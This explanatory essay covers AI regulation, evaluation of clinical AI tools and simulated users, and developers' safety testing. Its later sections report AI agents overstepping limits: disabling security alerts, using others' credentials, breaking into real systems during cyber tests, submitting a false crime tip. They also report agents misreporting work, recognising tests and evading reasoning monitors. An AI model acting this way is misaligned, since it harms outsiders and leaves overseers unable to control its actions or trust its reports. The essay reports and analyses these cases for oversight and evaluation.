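| Used inside its developer | Disputed. On Pistillo's reading, the developer must assess the model once it is part of a system that staff in the EU use. Signatories of the Code also assess models before release. | Under SB 53, a large frontier developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use and sends summaries to California. |
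| Sold through an interface | The developer documents the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer also tests it and reduces the risk. | Under SB 53, a large frontier developer publishes summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The FDA has no role unless the developer intends a medical use. |
| Built into a triage tool | The tool's maker tests the whole system, and a notified body (an officially designated assessor) usually checks the result. The hospital oversees its use and may have to assess the effects on patients' rights. | If the tool is a device, its maker gives the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. If it is exempt, the FDA does not review it before use. |

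Say an emergency department sees 60,000 patients a year, of whom 600 need immediate care, and the tool recognises 97% of those. It would give the other 18 too low a priority. The developer's assessment under SB 53 would not cover them, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Even if 100 hospitals used the tool and 1,800 patients a year waited too long, no single incident would come near the 50-person threshold. Only the checks in the last row of the table address this kind of harm.

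A nurse who pastes notes into an ordinary chatbot may get the same advice without any of those checks. In the EU, the hospital becomes a provider if it adopts this as its practice, but it may not know that one nurse is doing it. In the US, the chatbot is a device only if its developer intended such a use. A test based on intent gives companies a reason to describe their products vaguely, and it works worst for general-purpose models.

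### Whether research should be exempt

The main argument for exempting research is that a study exposes few people to harm and many researchers could not afford a product assessment. Recital 25 also cites the freedom of science. The case for exempting the triage paper is strong, because nobody yet knows which hospitals will use the model, how nurses will react to its suggestions or what other software it will run alongside. An assessment now would be mostly guesswork, and the tool's maker would have to repeat it. The exemption in Article 2(8) gives up little oversight here, because the maker must later show how it chose and checked its data, even though it did that work before the Act applied.

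Low exposure is a weaker reason to exempt research once researchers release the model itself. Anyone can then download it, including people whom no provider will supervise, and the researchers cannot take it back. This hardly matters for a small model that sorts nurses' notes, but it matters much more for a general-purpose model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because that danger exists even if no hospital or other organization deploys the model. An exemption for openly published science should probably cover only the first model, but the words "scientific research" do not distinguish between the two.

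Internal use is the largest gap. Postponing an assessment until release makes sense only if the model will be released, and a developer may keep its most capable model for itself indefinitely. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it, and cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. Pistillo adds that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover a company's weaker internal tools but not its strongest ones.

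The number of people with access is also a poor measure of exposure when a company uses a model internally. A few hundred engineers may use an unreleased coding agent, but the software it writes can reach everyone who uses the company's products. In the triage example, the agent might have written the code that passes the nurse's notes to the model. If that code drops the last line of a long note, the tool's maker should catch the fault when it tests the whole system. But no one outside the developer could catch a flaw the agent introduced into the developer's own security software.

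Legislators could deal with this gap without regulating every experiment. Under REACH, a chemist who uses a tonne or more of a substance a year loses the exemption for scientific research, whatever the motive. The AI Act has no such ceiling, but one could be based on what an internal system can do without a person's approval, such as changing the company's code or starting a training run. A student's experiment would stay exempt, as would a developer's study of a deliberately flawed model that cannot reach the company's other systems. A developer would have to assess an agent with broad access to the company's code before giving it to staff, even if the developer called the work research.

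## Testing a system in use instead of a model on a benchmark

Product law can require a company to test its triage tool, but a hospital cannot predict from a good benchmark score alone how many of its patients will wait too long. The number also depends on who comes to the emergency department, what nurses do with the tool's suggestions, and whether a doctor is free to act on them.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) divides safety testing into three levels. Capability evaluation examines the model's answers in isolation, human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the model, and systemic impact evaluation examines the institutions around those people and society as a whole. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes in its summary of the framework that capability tests give early signs of possible harm but are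 not enough to show that anyone will be harmed. Medicine has some of the best evidence on how results change from one level to the next, because hospitals record patient outcomes and doctors are used to running trials.

### The model's answers

Benchmarks cost little to run and are easy to repeat. If a model can't recognise pneumonia when given all the relevant facts, researchers can reject it without a trial on patients. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may reach the right answer without using the skill the question was meant to test.

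Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with a medical image. They then removed the images. On questions from the journal JAMA, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. On questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, it fell from 80.9% to 67.6%.

Guessing from the text is sometimes reasonable. A doctor who reads about a fever and a productive cough will suspect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions from the New England Journal that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images, but only 20% when the researchers also replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions.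 It had probably been relying on familiar combinations of questions and options. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images, the worst result on the benchmark, because it usually refused to answer, although a hospital would prefer a refusal to a confident guess.

For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a different option, which changed the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although some of the new images may have been harder to read. These results do not show that the models ignore images. With its images restored, GPT-5 scored 66.3% on the 175 questions, and shuffling the options did not lower that score. But the usual benchmark score does not distinguish answers based on the image from guesses.

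In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, which could not process images, on the public practice questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the test questions, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A hospital that chose the top-ranked model would therefore have bought software that could not process X-rays.

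Asadi and colleagues also asked models about images without supplying them. The models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses often included emergencies such as a heart attack. In a clinic, this could happen whenever an image fails to upload. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the problem because they supply every image.

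Evaluators can fix some of these faults by also testing the model without the images and by choosing a benchmark that resembles the planned use. Gu and colleagues had three clinicians rate benchmarks on ten dimensions, such as how closely one has to study the image. The JAMA questions required a lot of reasoning but were mostly solvable from the text, so they would be a poor test for software that reads scans. Even a good benchmark, however, uses data from different patients than those the system will be used on.

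### The same model among different patients

Suppose a model for detecting a disease has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease for whom it raises an alarm. Specificity is the share of people without the disease for whom it raises none. Prevalence is the share of everyone tested who has the disease. Together they determine the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true:

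positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 1,000 patients include 200 with it and 800 without. The model raises 160 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 80% of its alarms are true. In a general practice where 1% of patients have the disease, only 10 in 1,000 have it. The model raises 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% are true. It detects the disease as well as before, but a doctor has less reason to trust its alarms in the general practice. For 80% of its alarms to be true there, its specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.8%.

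In hospitals, sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place. In 2018 Epic Systems, a seller of patient-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

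The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Much of the difference came from how the two defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by flagging patients doctors have already begun to treat. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after the clinician intervened.

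In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. For each system they found the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

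| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alarms were more often true because the model raised few false ones there. If the model's specificity at MetroHealth had been the same as at Michigan, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been true. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach the hospital, which was more common at MetroHealth and Emory. A hospital also can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have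 missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases.

The results also depend on whether one counts patients or scores, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their visit, but only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of its onset. The per-patient figure is useful for deciding which patients to watch closely, but the per-score figure is much closer to what a nurse who had to respond to every high score would experience.

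The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, but more than 100 still used the original. These tests on local patients measure how accurate the alerts are, but they can't show whether nurses believe the alerts or whether anyone gets antibiotics sooner as a result.

### People working with the model

To test how people use a model, researchers have to compare them with people who don't have it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote medical scenarios, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a doctor or go to hospital. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or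 Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose a correct course of action in 56.3%, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose a correct course of action in less than 44.2%. This was no better than the control group, who did what they would have done anyway.

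Part of the problem was communication. People often did not know which symptoms to mention, and small differences in how they phrased a question led to very different answers. The models also gave a mix of good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, said in the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". His explanation fits the diagnoses better than the recommended actions. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong action in more than 40% of cases, and better communication would not have corrected those errors.

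The trial has limits. Participants were acting out a written case, and someone who actually has the headache may describe it better, or may be too frightened to describe it well. Newer chatbots have replaced the three models and may be better at asking for missing details. The researchers measured decisions rather than health outcomes, so they could not say whether anyone would have been harmed.

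### The institution around them

A hospital's staffing and rules can also change the result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a Swedish screening programme where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one that used AI to decide whether a scan needed one reader or two and to help radiologists find suspicious areas.

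The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They include cancers that screening missed, so they are closer to what matters to the women than a radiologist's agreement with a label. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening met that standard, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

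The other results favoured AI more clearly. Radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers (sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it) and raised no more false alarms (specificity was 98.5% in both groups). They also had fewer scans to read.

The trial is good evidence for the whole procedure, including the radiologists and the rule for assigning them. It does not show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from help in reading them, and it measured cancers rather than deaths. A hospital that bought the same software but stopped using a second reader for any scan would be using an untested procedure. The benefit might also differ in a country where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

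The study of Epic's second sepsis model is weaker on this point because it had no comparison group. Staff at all four health systems were already responding to the model's alerts, and the researchers did not set out to measure deaths. The alerts could also have inflated the model's measured accuracy, because the study defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and taken cultures. If an alert prompted a doctor to do both, the patient was more likely to count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the health systems adopted the new model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

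Trials of an institution also miss effects that appear after the trial ends or spread beyond the institution. A two-year study can't show whether radiologists who rely on AI will be worse at reading scans in ten years. To find out, someone has to keep collecting evidence after the system is released.

### Whether field studies take too long

The Swedish researchers enrolled their last participant in December 2022 and published these results in January 2026. A software company may replace its model several times in that time. The Oxford trial has the same problem, since few people would now choose GPT-4o for medical advice. Critics can reasonably ask whether a field study is worth the money if nobody still uses the system it describes.

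Findings about people may last longer than findings about a model. Patients who don't know which symptoms matter still won't know when the next chatbot comes out, although a better chatbot may ask about them. Benchmarks also go out of date, because developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored significantly higher when the prompt merely mentioned the benchmark's name.

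Most questions can also be answered with a much smaller study than the Swedish one, which had to be large because interval cancers are rare. A hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis to check, to within five percentage points, whether a sepsis model catches about 60% of cases. At the rates in the 2026 study, Emory would see that many patients in less than two weeks and Oregon in about 12 weeks.

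A hospital can test in stages. It would first run the model silently on its own patients, then let a few trained nurses use it with a doctor checking their decisions, and only then compare wards that use it with wards that don't. It could stop after any stage with bad results. The early stages are too small to detect rare harms, so passing them would justify a larger trial but not unsupervised use. Hospitals may also find it hard to return to silent testing once they depend on a model. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals needed one of them for patient care.

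The researchers found a partial solution that would also work for later updates. They kept the old model calculating scores in the background while the new one sent the alerts, so they could compare both on the same patients. A hospital could instead run each update in the background while its staff keep using the current version. This would reveal a drop in accuracy within weeks, without another randomised trial.

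Rules on re-testing should depend on what has changed. A silent comparison may be enough after an update that doesn't change the screen or the alerts. If the new version explains its advice differently, or if nurses start using a tool that only doctors used before, the hospital needs another test with people. If the hospital cuts staff because of the tool, the evidence from the old staffing level no longer applies. The change plans that US regulators accept for medical devices already set out some tests in advance, but a maker's plan can't cover every staffing decision a hospital makes.

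### How well simulated users predict real ones

Developers can have a language model play the user, which is cheaper than testing with people. Many evaluators do this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers.

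The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate with one of them was 77.8%. The simulated customers were easier to serve. They gave all the relevant details at once and politely tried something else when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. When the researchers instructed a simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled those people less overall.

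Participants' judgments of success also differed from the benchmark's results. τ-bench automatically checks whether the final database entry is exactly right. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, in some cases because the agent had correctly refused a request that the company's policy did not allow.

An average can hide large errors, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation*. They chose 18 τ-bench tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the agent's average was close to that, at 45.2%. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance explains some of this, because the researchers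 ran each task only five times in simulation, and a task the agent fails five times in a row may not be as hard as it looks.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded less often with the second group, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6% for the first. A company that tested only with simulated customers would have missed this difference in service.

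Simulated users do better at comparing models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four models and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each participant using that person's profile. Across all participants, the simulated users ranked the models in the same order as the people did, and the strength of their preferences correlated with the people's at 0.98. This is encouraging, though four is a small number of models to rank.

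The simulated user predicted individual preferences poorly. It picked its human counterpart's favourite model 32.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. By comparison, people's favourites matched their own separate ratings 68.8% of the time. The order of the models also strongly influenced the simulated user, which chose the model listed first in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in 7.2%.

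In conversations with real people, flattery built up because a flattering model made the user slightly more agreeable, and an agreeable user made the model more flattering. When a simulated user became more agreeable, the model became less flattering in its next reply. A developer looking for harm that grows over a long conversation could therefore miss it even after running thousands of simulated ones. Simulated users also avoided subjects such as abortion, and their conversations about emotional wellbeing varied far less than those of real people.

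Simulation is therefore reasonable for narrowing down many models and catching obvious faults, but not for estimating how often a system will fail with its real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of both easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank differently when people do the tasks, the developer knows not to rely on the simulation. If vulnerable people will use the tool, the people repeating the tasks should include some of them.

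### Who can do the testing

Machine learning researchers are well placed to examine a model's answers. They know how test questions leak into training data, and they thought of training a model without images to expose a faulty benchmark. But they may not know which questions need the image, which is why Gu and colleagues asked clinicians. Similarly, a reviewer who checked only the mathematics of Epic's first sepsis model might have found nothing wrong with the reported 0.76 to 0.83. To see the problem, the reviewer would have had to know how hospitals bill for sepsis and how doctors treat it.

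Testing how people perform with a model requires someone who can design experiments on human behaviour and someone who knows the task. The Oxford team included researchers who study the internet's effects on society, a general practitioner and a biomedical engineer. To test a system across an institution such as a hospital, evaluators need statisticians who can design a trial, and nurses, doctors and managers who know what happens after an alert. The researchers who tested Epic's second model came from critical care, emergency medicine and medical informatics, among other fields.

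Few of these people review papers for machine learning conferences, and NeurIPS has said that its reviewers do not cover medicine well enough. Adding a doctor to the panel would help with choosing test questions and defining the disease. But peer review still would not test the system in use, because reviewers can't watch nurses respond to alerts or find out what happened to the patients.

That leaves much of the work to deployers, and many are not equipped for it. An editorial published with the first Michigan study argued that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The four health systems in the 2026 study had such staff, and most were affiliated with universities. A small hospital with the same software may have nobody who can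 choose a threshold for its own patients. It could share an evaluation team with nearby hospitals, but each hospital would still need its own results.

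## Evaluation by the companies that build the models

A small hospital that cannot test its own triage tool has to rely on checks by the tool's maker and by the developer of the underlying model. As research moves into product companies, the developer becomes the only organisation that can run some of these checks. It holds the model itself, including unfinished versions and versions without safety filters. It also keeps logs of how people use its products and employs the people who trained the model. A university group studying the same model usually has to use the same interface as paying customers.

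Developers know less about the products that other companies build on their models than about their own. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered the company's own app but not businesses that use its models through an API. Even if a developer could read every note that nurses sent to a triage tool, it would not learn which patients got worse in the waiting room.

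### From capability tests to a system card

In a release evaluation, testers measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. OpenAI sets thresholds for this in advance, called High and Critical, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Both models reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical threats. Astra also reached High for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. No model OpenAI had previously released to the public had reached that threshold.

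Testers also try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI found that its new models resisted some jailbreaks less well than earlier models did, and it changed which high-risk requests the new models refuse. In thezvi's view, this only partly solved the problem.

A model can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse it, so developers test its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as they intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods. The first is a fixed set of tests built around known failures, such as an agent that carries on after somebody has explicitly denied it permission. OpenAI can repeat these tests on every new model, but they can only detect failures that somebody has already thought of.

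The second method is to monitor the model during training and internal use. This is how OpenAI caught an agent that had switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The third method is to give other AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for ways to make the model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

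All of this is harder if the model can tell that it is being tested. When OpenAI compared tests with real use, the models that reasoned most about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use, so the tests made them look worse than they were. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that thinks somebody is watching. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models but did not reliably show how often each would misbehave. Simulated customers have much the same weakness. The problem is growing, since Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

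The company then decides whether to release the model, and to whom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi explains that Anthropic's chief executive and board are among those who can veto a big advance in capabilities, but that the company can change this policy whenever it likes. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and judged them too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding security flaws. It published a system card, which thezvi discusses in *Claude Mythos*, but at first gave access only to organisations that would use the model to repair software. General release followed in June, once Anthropic had stronger safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the delay used up a good part of the company's lead of several months over competitors, according to his account, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

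A system card is the developer's public account of a model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers safety tests before release, breaches of the company's usage policy, the models' behaviour when they operate a computer, and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Companies usually publish the card on the day of release, so outsiders see the evidence only after the company has decided to release the model. The disclosures can still be useful to a hospital that plans to have a model summarise patient records. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

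### What companies study and publish

Each system card covers one model or a small group of them. To find out what companies study more generally, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The researchers classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

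Because many papers have authors from several institutions, the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, safety and reliability accounted for about one in six company papers and one in eight university papers. Company papers on generative AI were also cited more, averaging 78 citations each compared with 22 for university papers.

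Companies concentrated their safety research on alignment and testing, and Strauss and colleagues regard most of this as work on models before release. They used two language models to sort the testing papers, and only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with what happens after release. This share was similar for companies and universities. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both to keep their products safe.

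The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-stakes topics in deployment. After dividing the credit, they found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, which is 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
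| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publicise harm from their own products, and that many of their researchers worry more about future catastrophes than about present uses. The row on accuracy fits the first explanation. Companies wrote nearly as many papers on accuracy as universities did, despite publishing fewer than half as many papers overall, and customers soon notice when a chatbot invents facts. No paper in the collection covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, both of which may keep customers coming back.

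Commercial incentives cannot explain why the universities' share was only 6%, since university researchers have no product to protect. These researchers do, however, lack logs of how people use the companies' products. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to share samples of usage data with verified researchers and give accredited auditors deeper access, with some legal protection for both sides.

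The counts are less precise than they appear. A language model put each safety paper into one of eight categories using only its title and abstract, and the researchers do not report checking its choices against human labels. The "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)" category included several papers on flattery, which affects people who are already using a product, so part of the concentration on work before release comes from how the researchers named their categories. The search for medical papers used keywords such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper about patients that used none of them.

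The study also left out system cards, where companies report much of their testing, so it measures what companies publish as research, not everything they check. Its data end in March 2025 and so exclude the risk reports and accounts of incidents that Anthropic has published since. Including these could change the findings considerably, although most concern Anthropic's own use of its models rather than their use in hospitals or banks.

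### METR's verdict on a risk report

Anthropic's risk reports cover several models at once, including some it has not released. The company tried out risk reports in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and a review by the nonprofit METR. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the report's most formal part, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argues that its models are probably not hiding strong abilities, and that the misbehaviour it already knows about should do little harm. It thinks severe misalignment across everything a model does is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards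 would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain situations. Anthropic also thinks its own use of the models is more likely to lead to catastrophe than its customers' use. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, but the review is hardly independent because Claude is the model under assessment.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. Its previous report had called it very low, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

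METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

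The reviewers found the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but left out of the public one led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. If the risk is low because a model cannot yet do enough damage, it may not stay low with the next model, even if the safeguards are no worse. Someone who read only the public report would also have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

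METR reached similar conclusions about a different danger, that AI will speed up research faster than anyone can manage. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the claim that this risk was very low. METR had much more access for its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. This time it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates" how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

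### Harm to outsiders before release

Companies usually test models before release to protect the public, but the tests can also affect people outside the company. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models, one of them an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident was in April. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

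The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. They had also left out the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products, because they wanted to measure what the models could do without these safeguards. As a result, for a few months some outsiders had less protection from these models than they would have had from a finished product.

Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. The review eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Only automated monitors can search that many transcripts, and only the developer can run them unless it shares its records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and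 alerts a person.

Less serious incidents occurred in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a software flaw, or got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rated the impact minimal, informed the agencies and briefed the White House. In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

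On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real killing to a website that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions did not forbid it to submit forms, and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The website treated the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

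Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and informed the police nine days later. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The website's spam filter, which was not one of Anthropic's precautions, kept the harm small. A review board would probably never have considered the exercise, because Anthropic was studying a model and not people.

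Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also tried its new safeguards on the reported cases, and they blocked every one. Blocking known cases is a minimum requirement, since the safeguards may still miss unfamiliar ones. Search Engine Journal adds that developers normally run public benchmarks for web search on the live internet, so other companies may have had incidents that they have not found or disclosed.

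### Safety research with quicker results

Safety researchers inside companies are also turning to more practical work. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, would focus on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had hoped to explain neural networks completely, but this has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on them. Lindsey warns that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

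The shift toward applications should make the team more useful soon. A tool that reads a model's internal activity might reveal that the model has recognised a test, even when its answers don't mention it. Researchers will also learn faster from a monitor that runs every day than from a theory that nobody can yet apply.

The search for evidence that would hold for much more capable models could suffer. A monitor shows only what it detects, whereas a full account of how a model works could in principle explain why it behaves well and when it would stop. The loss matters more if the good behaviour of today's models is a poor guide to how later ones will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models well aligned but is very worried about later ones.

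Longer-term work continues outside the AI companies. Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. A nonprofit can do theory without owning a frontier model, but it would find it harder to take over detailed research on the model's internal workings, because the developer controls access. Outsiders can study models that anyone may download, but these don't include the most capable ones.

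Anthropic's decision seems reasonable for one team whose original goal had proved so hard. It would do more harm if every developer made the same choice, because nobody else could do that part of the work on the strongest models. More practical safety research also won't necessarily fill the gaps that Strauss and colleagues found. For example, a monitor that catches an agent escaping its test environment won't show whether a triage tool delays treatment.

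### Testing one's own product

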